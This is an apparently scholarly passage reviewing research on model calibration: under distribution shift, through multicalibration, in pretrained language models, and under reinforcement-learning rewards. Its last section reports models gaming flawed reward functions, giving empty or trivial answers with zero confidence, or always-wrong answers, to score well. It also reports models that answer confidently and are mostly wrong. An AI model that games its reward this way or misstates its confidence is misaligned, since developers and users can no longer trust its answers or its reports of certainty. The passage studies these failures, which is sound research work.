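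Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) showed in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* that the best correction depends on how often the model is wrong in the calibration data, even if the images come from a single source. Their network made about 27 mistakes for every 100 right answers on held-out ImageNet photographs. They built calibration sets from these photographs with different proportions of mistakes. Corrections worked well on ordinary test images when fitted on sets with a similar ratio of mistakes to right answers, and badly when the ratio was very different. The experiment is a base-rate shift in which the outcome is whether the model's answer is right.

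Zou and colleagues therefore fit two corrections, one on ordinary data and one on a hard set with ten wrong answers for every right one. They blend the two according to the model's average confidence on the new, unlabeled data, giving the hard-set correction more weight when confidence is lower. This generally improved calibration on their shifted test sets.

The method works only if average confidence falls when the model starts making more mistakes. This may not happen with the satellite-trained encoders. Their internal representations changed less under corruption than those of the other encoders, and their confidence barely changed even when their representations did. About 14% of their test cases combined a large change in representation, high confidence and a wrong answer, compared with 6% for encoders trained on everyday photographs. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that rigid representations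 keep confidence high, but their evidence is correlational, and one rigid encoder was the least overconfident.

### Calibration in every environment

Calibration can carry over if the relation between the model's output and the outcome stays the same. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two hospitals where this relation differs. A model gives some patients in each hospital a 0.9 probability of being ill, but 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other.

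If both hospitals contribute the same number of such patients, 90% of them are ill overall, so the model looks perfectly calibrated on the combined data. But the same output corresponds to a different rate of illness in each hospital, which suggests that the model relies on some feature whose connection with illness varies. If so, we have little reason to expect that 90% of such patients in a third hospital would be ill.

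Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, found the same problem in practice. They pooled ordinary photographs with 75 distorted versions of them and fitted one temperature to the pool. Calibration was much worse on individual versions than on the pool as a whole.

Wald and colleagues therefore require calibration in each environment separately. An environment is a set of cases gathered under the same conditions, such as one hospital's patients or, for a model rating its own answers, one kind of question. For every output p and every training environment e, the requirement is

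E[Y | f(X) = p, environment e] = p.

If a model is calibrated in every training environment, it is also invariant, meaning that among cases with the same output, the event is equally common in every training environment. Conversely, an invariant model can be calibrated in all of them by relabelling its outputs. If 85% of the patients rated 0.9 are ill in both hospitals, the model is invariant but miscalibrated, and replacing 0.9 with 0.85 fixes it in both. Relabelling cannot worsen the Brier score in any training environment, because predicting the true rate gives the best expected score.

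A model that is calibrated in each of several environments is also calibrated on every mixture of them, including mixtures nobody has observed. Suppose a new population draws 80% of its patients from one hospital and 20% from another. Among patients rated 0.9, the share who are ill is a weighted average of the shares in the two hospitals. If both shares are 90%, the average is 90% whatever the weights. If they are 85% and 95%, the average can fall anywhere in between, depending on the weights. Calibration on a pooled sample protects only against sampling error in that pool, not against a change in the mixture.

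We need a further assumption about what can change before we can expect calibration to carry over to a hospital unlike any mixture of the earlier ones. Wald and colleagues divide the inputs into stable and spurious features. In their lung cancer example, stable features include smoking and signs of disease on an X-ray. Marks that technicians add to the X-rays are spurious, because their relation to cancer depends on each hospital's habits.

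Their main theorem concerns an idealized case in which the outcome has the same base rate everywhere and the features follow normal (Gaussian) distributions within the ill and healthy groups. Only the distributions of the spurious features differ between environments. The model is linear, meaning that it converts a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, into a probability. If there are d spurious features, and the model is calibrated in more than 2d environments that differ in a sufficiently general way, then its weights on all the spurious features are zero. It is therefore calibrated in every other environment of this type.

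The proof rests on how much evidence a given score provides. In environment i, let m_i be the average score of ill patients minus that of healthy patients, and let v_i be the variance of the score within each group. If half the patients are ill and the average scores of the two groups lie equally far above and below zero, Bayes' rule gives

log odds of illness at score s = (m_i / v_i) × s.

The model converts a given score into the same probability in every environment, so it can be calibrated in all of them only if m_i / v_i is the same in each. Each environment adds an equation that the model's weights must satisfy. Spurious features change m_i and v_i from one environment to the next, and with enough environments, the model can satisfy all the equations only if it ignores those features. Exceptions are possible, but they have probability zero if the environments vary at random.

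With too few environments, a model can pass a calibration test by luck. Suppose it adds a stable measurement to a spurious one. The stable measurement averages 1 unit higher in ill patients than in healthy ones, with a variance of 1 in each group.

| Hospital | Average difference in the spurious measurement, ill minus healthy | Its variance | m / v | Share ill among patients rated 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
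| A | 1 | 1 | 2 / 2 = 1 | 90% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 / 3 = 1 | 90% |
| C | −3 | 1 | −2 / 2 = −1 | 10% |

The model is calibrated in hospitals A and B because the larger difference in B comes with proportionally more noise. In hospital C the spurious measurement is lower in ill patients, so the model's probabilities are badly wrong. If C is one of the training hospitals, only a model that ignores the spurious measurement can be calibrated in all three. This fits the theorem, which requires at least three environments when there is one spurious feature.

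A model that gave every patient a probability of 0.5 would also be calibrated in all three hospitals, so Wald and colleagues combine calibration with the usual training loss, which rewards accurate predictions. Their theorem assumes unlimited data from each environment. It also assumes a fixed base rate, so it doesn't cover a new hospital where the disease is more common. They present the theorem as motivation for their methods rather than a full justification.

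In their experiments, they added a penalty for calibration error in each training environment. On microscope slides from a hospital absent from training, fine-tuning with the penalty raised standard models' accuracy at recognizing tumour tissue from 66.7% to 75.8%. The size of this gain is uncertain because the standard models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across training runs. For classifying land use from satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%.

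They also trained 300 models to classify handwritten digits whose colours were a misleading clue. Models with a lower average ECE across the training environments were much more accurate when the relation between colour and digit was reversed (the correlation between ECE and accuracy was −0.92). These results support the claim that calibration in several environments discourages reliance on spurious features. However, they cover only accuracy in the new environment, so they don't show how well calibrated the models were there.

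Yu and colleagues measured calibration in new environments directly. Their method finds the best temperature for each environment, then fits a linear regression that predicts this temperature from the network's internal representation of an image. Each new image gets its own temperature, and no one has to specify its environment.

| Average ECE in environments absent from calibration | Uncorrected | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
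|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope images of cells | 0.262 | 0.138 | 0.053 |
| Distorted photographs | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Photographs of landmarks | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

These figures are for ResNet-50, a standard image network. For the cell images, using four environments cut the error in 14 others by more than half relative to a single temperature. The gains on the other two datasets were smaller. Yu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in a new environment. The bound grows with the error in the known environments and with the distance between the new environment and the closest mixture of them. It also includes a term that is large if no single correction works well for both the new environment and that mixture. Variety therefore helps most when the new conditions resemble some combination of the old ones.

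### Calibration in many overlapping groups

When all the data comes from one place, there are no separate environments to compare, but a developer can still check calibration within groups, such as women, smokers and people over 60. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a model to be approximately calibrated in every group of a large collection. The groups can overlap, so the same person may belong to hundreds of them.

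In the earlier example with two types of question, this would rule out the model that gave 0.8 for every question and leave the one that gave 0.9 for one type and 0.6 for the other, which was calibrated for every mixture of the two.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* shows that multicalibration is possible for any collection of sufficiently large groups, with a model only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. The basic algorithm looks for a group in which the predictions are too high or too low on average, corrects them there, and repeats. It eventually stops because each correction lowers the Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and the score cannot fall below zero.

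Multicalibration was designed to protect minorities from systematically wrong predictions. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed in *Universal adaptability* that it also helps with populations that were not sampled. They wanted to estimate the average outcome in a target population, such as its death rate, from labelled data on a different source population.

The standard method is propensity weighting, a form of importance weighting, which analysts have to repeat for every new target population. Kim and colleagues instead train one model on the source data and average its predictions over the people in each target. They call a model universally adaptable if, for any target, this estimate's error is at most slightly larger than propensity weighting's.

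Their version of multicalibration replaces groups with weighting functions c(x), which can count some people more than others. For every c in a chosen collection, it requires

|E_source[c(X) × (Y − f(X))]| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. An ordinary group is the special case in which c is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else.

The link to new populations takes one line. Let w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x). If people with the same features have the same probability of the outcome in both populations, then

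E_target[Y − f(X)] = E_source[w(X) × (Y − f(X))].

The left side is the error in the estimated average for the target. The right side is the quantity that multicalibration keeps below α if w is in the collection. Each weighting function in the collection represents a possible target population, so training a model to be multicalibrated on the source data bounds the error for all of them. If w is only close to a function in the collection, the bound loosens by an amount that depends on how much the two differ.

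This guarantee is about averages, so a model could estimate a target population's death rate correctly while giving probabilities too high for some people and too low for others. The argument extends to calibration if, for each probability p, the condition also holds among the cases where the model outputs p. Applying the same equation to only those cases then shows that the event happens in about a fraction p of them in the target population.

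Kim and colleagues tested the method on two American health surveys linked to death records. In the source survey, which had 20,050 participants, 27.7% died within 15 years. In the target survey, the figure was 17.6%, largely because its participants were younger. The table shows each estimate's error for the target survey, in percentage points. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

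| Group in the target | Actual death rate | Source average | Propensity weighting | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Women | 16.5% | 8.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Aged 75 and over | 86.3% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

Multicalibration halved the forest's overall error but made the estimate for the oldest group worse. It removed most of the large error for young adults, although the estimate for that group was still nearly twice the actual rate. Even so, a single model trained without any target data did about as well as weights fitted to the target.

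The choice of weighting functions matters more when the shift is large. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used 31,319 online interviews to estimate how many people had voted in the 2014 midterm elections, and artificially exaggerated the differences between the source and the target. When they used decision trees to look for miscalibrated groups, the model performed well when the shift followed a decision tree but made considerable errors when it followed a logistic curve. When they used linear functions instead, the error was low overall.

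Multicalibration at one hospital also doesn't reveal whether the same features imply a different risk at another. If technicians at the source hospital usually mark the X-rays of cancer patients, a model can be calibrated there for both marked and unmarked X-rays but miscalibrated where technicians use the marks differently. Detecting this requires labelled cases from hospitals with different marking habits, as in the theorem by Wald and colleagues.

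### How varied the sample must be

A calibration sample can contain cases in different proportions from the target population, but it must include every kind of case that the target contains. For shifts that change only which inputs occur, *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) bounds the gap between a correction's average loss on the calibration data and its average loss on the target. The bound grows with the variance of the same ratio w(x), which is higher when the calibration sample covers the target less evenly.

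Suppose 10% of the target's questions are of type A and 90% are of type B. If the calibration sample has the opposite mixture, w is 1/9 for type A and 9 for type B, and its variance is 7.1. If the sample is balanced, w is 0.2 for type A and 1.8 for type B, and its variance is 0.64. The balanced sample doesn't match the target either, but it covers both types well, so the variance of w never exceeds 1, whatever the target's mixture. If the sample has no type B questions at all, w is unbounded and the bound no longer provides any guarantee.

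Gong and colleagues therefore collect calibration data from several sources, sort it into clusters of similar images and fit a temperature to each cluster. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest cluster. This method doesn't need unlabeled images from the target. On Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects, its ECE was still 8.86 percentage points lower than that of leading methods that use such images to adapt to a particular target.

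Covering all the inputs is enough only if the relation between inputs and outcomes is stable. When some signals are unreliable, the sample must also include conditions in which those signals relate differently to the outcome. For example, researchers would not learn that the marks on X-rays are a poor guide to cancer from a thousand hospitals that all mark X-rays the same way, but they might from three hospitals that mark them differently, even if none of the three resembled the hospital where doctors eventually use the model.

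## Why pretrained language models are often calibrated

The text that language models learn from is a badly skewed sample. It mentions murders more often than blinks, and it covers what people like to write about, which may not be what they ask a model. Yet base models, which are trained only to predict this text, are often well calibrated on exams and quizzes without having been calibrated on them.

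OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early example by comparing GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. On part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the base model had an ECE of 0.007 and the post-trained model had an ECE of 0.074. The two versions did equally well on multiple-choice questions across the exams OpenAI tried, so post-training had changed the model's confidence much more than its knowledge.

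Later comparisons also found worse calibration after instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested six models in base and instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised ECE by 13.1 points. The chat template, the formatting that separates a user's messages from the model's, added another 2.7 points to ECE. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were less calibrated than their base versions in every language tested.

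Calibration on multiple-choice questions depends on their format. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models were well calibrated when they saw all the options and answered with a letter, and calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

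Calibration is less surprising when the whole answer is one letter, because pretraining scores the model's probability for each token with a proper scoring rule. Calibration on longer answers is harder to explain, because the loss depends on the exact wording and doesn't account for whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that the GPT-4 result concerns only multiple choice, not the text a model generates.

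### From predicting tokens to calibrated answers

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why pretrained models are often calibrated on longer answers. They sample a model's replies to a question and define its confidence as the share that give its most common answer, whatever the wording. They call a model semantically calibrated when this confidence matches the accuracy of its most common answers.

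Suppose that on some set of questions a model's most common answer always gets 70% of its replies but is correct on only 60% of the questions. A simple change would lower its loss. Multiply the probability of every wording of the most common answer by 6/7, and the probability of every other reply by 4/3. The model's confidence is now 60%. On the 60% of questions where the common answer is correct, the log loss rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154. On the other 40%, it falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288. The average change is

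0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove this in general. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if and only if adjusting the probability of its most common answer, based on its confidence in that answer, cannot reduce its loss on those questions.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version of the argument. It takes all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and compares their total probability under the model with their total share of the training distribution. If the two totals differ, rescaling the model's probabilities for those texts would lower its loss, so the difference should be small after pretraining.

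The next step is to assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The model doesn't have to be the best possible one, as long as no simple change would make it better. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a theorem that partly supports this assumption. If small networks can represent a set of adjustments, minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from those adjustments. They also argue that the assumption suits language models better than image classifiers. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care about the number of wrong labels and often keep training while the held-out loss gets worse, which may be why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

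The last step concerns which adjustments are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can make an answer less likely only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, beginning with the first. Lowering a confidence of 70% to 60% multiplies the odds by 9/14. For each possible next token, let g be the chance that a reply continuing with that token will end up giving the most common answer. The required change is

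new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − 5g/14).

Suppose the question is about the capital of Australia, and replies can open in three ways.

| First word | Old probability | Chance that the reply will say Canberra | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 50% | 100% | 42.9% |
| "The" | 40% | 50% | 43.8% |
| "Sydney" | 10% | 0% | 13.3% |

After "The", the same rule lowers the chance of Canberra from 50% to 39%. The overall chance is then 0.429 + 0.438 × 0.39, or 60%, as intended.

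To make this adjustment, a model must be able to predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to say Canberra, but it doesn't need to know that Canberra is correct. The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be semantically calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers. Only the equivalence between calibration and loss has a full proof, so Nakkiran and colleagues describe the mechanism as a conjecture and test its predictions.

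### Which models and answers were calibrated

Their tests covered four families of open models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). Each prompt began with five solved examples, and each model answered every question 50 times. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, by writing out their reasoning before the answer (chain of thought). This produced more than 650 evaluations.

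| | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all calibrated | Nearly all calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned models | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on school mathematics, overconfident on competition mathematics |

Among base models answering directly, the more accurate ones were no better calibrated, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. In Anthropic's earlier multiple-choice tests, larger models were better calibrated, but those tests measured the probabilities of answer letters, which may behave differently from the frequencies of sampled answers.

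Chain of thought made base models underconfident because their errors were spread over many different answers. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 solutions to a problem reach the right answer, while the other 20 contain different mistakes and reach many different wrong answers. The most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. If most problems follow this pattern, the model's most common answer is right close to 100% of the time, and its confidence is far too low. Putting more probability on the most common answer would lower the loss, but the model cannot identify that answer before it has worked through the problem.

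Nakkiran and colleagues also tested this explanation. They trained a small add-on to each of five base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from a school mathematics question alone. They did this for three answer styles, giving 15 combinations. Calibration was good where the add-on predicted the model's answers well, but poor with chain of thought and with the smallest model's full-sentence answers, where the add-on failed. Training the add-on required no correct answers, so the method can indicate where a base model will be calibrated without using labelled data.

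The effect of instruction tuning on calibration depended on the training method. One comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained further on example replies, and one with additional training to favour the higher-rated of two replies. The first two were trained by minimizing log loss and were better calibrated than the third, whose training objective was not a proper scoring rule.

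Some post-trained models still contain the information needed for good calibration. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely fixed a post-trained model's calibration on three sets of questions.

### What the mechanism requires of the training text

A model could have the lowest achievable loss on its training text as a whole while being overconfident on trivia and underconfident on mathematics. It will be calibrated on trivia only if no easy adjustment would lower its loss there. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their theory requires this condition to hold for every set of questions on which they measure calibration. They consider it plausible if each set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text.

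This requirement is the same as multicalibration, which means calibration within each of many groups. A language model can meet it if it can predict its own answers and distinguish between kinds of questions. Trivia and school mathematics are easy to tell apart, so the model can learn a separate correction for each.

The requirement explains how skewed text can produce calibrated models. If a model is calibrated on trivia and on mathematics separately, it will also be calibrated on an exam that mixes them in different proportions from the web. This difference in proportions is the selection on inputs that doesn't harm a flexible model. However, the model must have seen enough of each kind of question. Correcting the overconfidence in the earlier example lowers the loss by 0.023 per answer. If such answers make up one in a million training texts, the correction lowers the average loss by about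 0.00000002, so training is unlikely to make it unless it also helps elsewhere.

The evidence that the requirement is met is indirect. Nakkiran and colleagues can only argue that pretraining text is large and varied enough for models to behave as if they had trained on each of the four datasets, which contain the kinds of questions that are common on the web. They expect a different result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about which people often hold false beliefs. One question asks for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor. The answer is Perkins, but in pretraining text "Elvis" and "singer" appear far more often with Presley.

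The answer format may matter even here. Anthropic's researchers found that large base models could be well calibrated on TruthfulQA when given lettered answer options, but Nakkiran and colleagues did not test open-ended answers to its questions.

Base models are calibrated on enough kinds of questions to help correct other models' confidence. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, choose a temperature for a post-trained model by matching its confidence to a base model's on new, unlabeled questions. They use only questions on which the two models give the same answer, because otherwise the base model's confidence refers to a different answer. Including questions on which the models disagreed made the post-trained model underconfident.

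This method reduced the average ECE of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.098 for ordinary temperature scaling with labelled questions. The base model can come from another developer. Luo and colleagues used the base version of Gemma 3 12B to reduce the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070. Unlike a temperature fitted to old data, this method can adapt to new conditions, as long as the base model is calibrated on the new questions.

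### Imitating authors who know more or less

There is also a good argument that imitation should produce badly calibrated models. A model that imitates people copies how confident they sound, and their confidence reflects what they know, not what the model knows. The model will therefore sound too sure when the writer knew more than it does, and will hedge or repeat mistakes it could have avoided when the writer knew less.

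To see why, let h be a fact that the author knew and the model does not. The model's best prediction of the text x is an average over the possible facts:

P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h).

Sampling from P(x) gives the same results as first guessing h and then writing as the author would have written if the guess were true. For example, a biographer looks up a birthday and states it without hedging, so a model that has never seen the birthday picks a date and states it without hedging too.

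Suppose a model has learned 30% of the birthdays it is asked about, and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the rest. If we sample many replies to each question, the model looks well calibrated, because it gives the same date every time for the birthdays it knows, and its confidence in any one date is about 0.3% for the others. But every individual reply sounds certain, and only about 30% of them are true. Better imitation would not make the replies sound less certain, because the biographies the model imitates state birthdays with certainty.

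The two arguments are compatible because they concern different kinds of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues' mechanism applies to how often a model gives each answer, and the imitation argument applies to the confidence it expresses in words. Log loss makes both match the training text. How often people write "I'm 90% sure" depends on their knowledge and habits, so a base model can accurately imitate their use of the phrase without being right 90% of the time when it uses it.

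Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong. Each reply sounded certain, but their disagreement showed that the model was guessing.

Calibration does not prevent a model from making false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a base model will make them, even if its training text contains none. For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The bound weakens if the model is miscalibrated, so a base model can't generally avoid these errors while matching the distribution of its training text.

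A model's answers match the true frequencies only where its training text does, so the model will give a high probability to a misconception that most writers share. Solved examples in the prompt probably help, because they make the text look like an answer key, in which the next answer is usually correct. This would fit Anthropic's finding that such examples improve calibration. But its researchers note that pretraining is a form of imitating humans, and that their tests don't distinguish the truth from what humans say.

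### Predicting what the model itself knows

A model that reported its own knowledge, rather than an author's, would need some ability to judge what it knows. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested two forms of this ability.

In the first test, a model estimated the probability that one of its own answers was true. Without examples in the prompt, its estimates were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. With 20 examples, they were reasonably well calibrated, and the answers it rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall.

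In the second test, the researchers trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the share of correct ones as the target. The predictions responded sensibly to new information, even though the training questions came without any accompanying text. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. Adding an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%.

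Such predictions might reflect how hard a question is for any model, rather than whether this particular model can answer it. To separate the two, the researchers compared two models of the same size, A and B, with different pretraining text. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average prediction was 46% and B's was 41%. On those that only B answered correctly, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. The predictions therefore partly reflected each model's own ability to answer, but this changed them by only 5 to 7 percentage points.

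The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often not on other kinds. The table compares a model trained only on trivia with one trained on the first four kinds of question, and neither trained on GSM8K.

| Test questions | Trivia training: AUROC | Trivia training: Brier score | Varied training: AUROC | Varied training: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
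| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, discrimination transferred much better than calibration. The trivia-trained model's probabilities separated the problems it would solve from those it wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the model with varied training. On the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant probability of 50% would have scored.

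Varied training also improved both the Brier score and calibration on GSM8K, which was new to both models. The Brier scores there make the model's probability estimates look better than they are, because it got most of the problems wrong and could score well by giving low probabilities throughout. Despite the better calibration, the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

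## How the reward shapes a model's confidence

Pretraining pulls a language model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its text because log loss is a proper scoring rule. Reinforcement learning replaces that loss with a reward, which may lack this property. Under the most common reward, stating confidence accurately does not increase a model's reward. Adding a proper scoring rule can give accurate confidence statements the highest expected reward, but some ways of adding it also let a model increase its reward by deliberately answering wrongly.

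### Rewards for correctness alone

Let p be the probability that a model's answer is right and q the confidence it states. A correctness-only reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence q. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.6 per answer, whether it states a confidence of 10%, 60% or 100%. The reward therefore doesn't make a model calibrated or keep it calibrated. Any change in the model's confidence is a side effect of training it to answer correctly.

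This reward also makes guessing better than abstaining. Graders usually count "I don't know" as wrong, so it earns 0, while a guess earns p. A model with no information about someone's birthday can name a random date and earn 1/365 on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever chance the model assigns to each answer. At least one of the possible answers is right, so their chances of being right add up to at least 1. If there are finitely many, at least one has a chance above zero, and giving that answer beats abstaining.

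Benchmarks create the same incentive, because developers use benchmark scores to choose among models and training methods. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

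A classic remedy is to penalize errors. Choose a threshold t, and give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Answering with a 60% chance of being right scores −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. With an 80% chance it scores 0.2, so the model should answer.

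Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust to it as students do in exams. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried to reduce errors by having each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy grading, this method lowered every model's score, for example from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the method raised every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

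The experiment also showed that the models were overconfident. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the double-checking method, so they would have done better by never answering. The models were not trained further, so the experiment shows how scoring affects the choice between methods, not what a model would learn from such penalties.

Damani and colleagues point out that a model trained with a fixed reward for abstaining learns only whether its chance of being right is above or below a single threshold. If the threshold is 50%, the model has no reason to distinguish a 55% chance from a 95% chance. They add that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them, and so stop improving.

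### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues instead have the model answer every question and state a confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the squared error of the confidence from the usual reward:

reward = Y − (q − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns 0.99 if the model states 90% confidence, but only 0.19 if it states 10%. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%.

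The expected value of the squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), by the same calculation that shows the Brier score to be proper. The expected reward is therefore

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The model controls its stated confidence q directly, and its average reward is highest when q equals p, its chance of being right, because the last term is then zero. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%.

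When a model's stated confidence equals p, the answer's chance of being right, the expected reward is p², which rises with p. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, while one with a 30% chance has an expected reward of 0.09. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right.

RLCR doesn't discourage guessing, but the model should now report low confidence when it guesses. A blank answer with zero confidence earns 0, while even a very unlikely guess earns slightly more on average if the model states its confidence accurately.

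The reward also changes how much the model gains from becoming more accurate. Under a correctness-only reward, raising p by 0.1 always adds 0.1 to the expected reward. Under RLCR, raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. The incentive to improve is therefore weaker on questions the model usually gets wrong and stronger on those it usually gets right.

### Rewards that favour wrong answers

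RLCR needs both of its terms. With the squared error alone, an answer with probability p of being right earns an expected reward of −p(1 − p) when its confidence is accurate. An answer with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns −0.21, more than the −0.24 for one with a 60% chance. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, the highest possible reward.

Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the log score replaces the squared error, so that the model earns 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With accurate confidence, the expected reward is

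p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.6 this is 0.6 − 0.306 − 0.367, or about −0.07. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model gives it zero confidence, so the model does better by giving that answer than one that is probably right. The wrong answer earns more until p reaches about 0.65.

The table gives the expected reward for accurate confidence under five reward functions. A reward function is safe only if its expected reward never falls from left to right.

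| Reward | p = 0 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Squared error only | 0 | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Correctness plus log score | 0 | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 0 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness minus the squared error (RLCR) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

Damani and colleagues saw models exploit both flaws. They took a model already trained to answer accurately and trained it further on the squared error alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its ECE and Brier score were also zero, the best possible scores. When they applied the reward only to the text that discusses and states confidence, the model had no incentive to change its answers, and accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

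One test of the log score used a task with a lot of unavoidable uncertainty. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. When the reward was correctness plus the log score, the model almost always answered −1 with zero confidence. With RLCR, it made real predictions, was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

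The log score did not cause accuracy to collapse on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with RLCR. An incentive to answer wrongly therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to do so.

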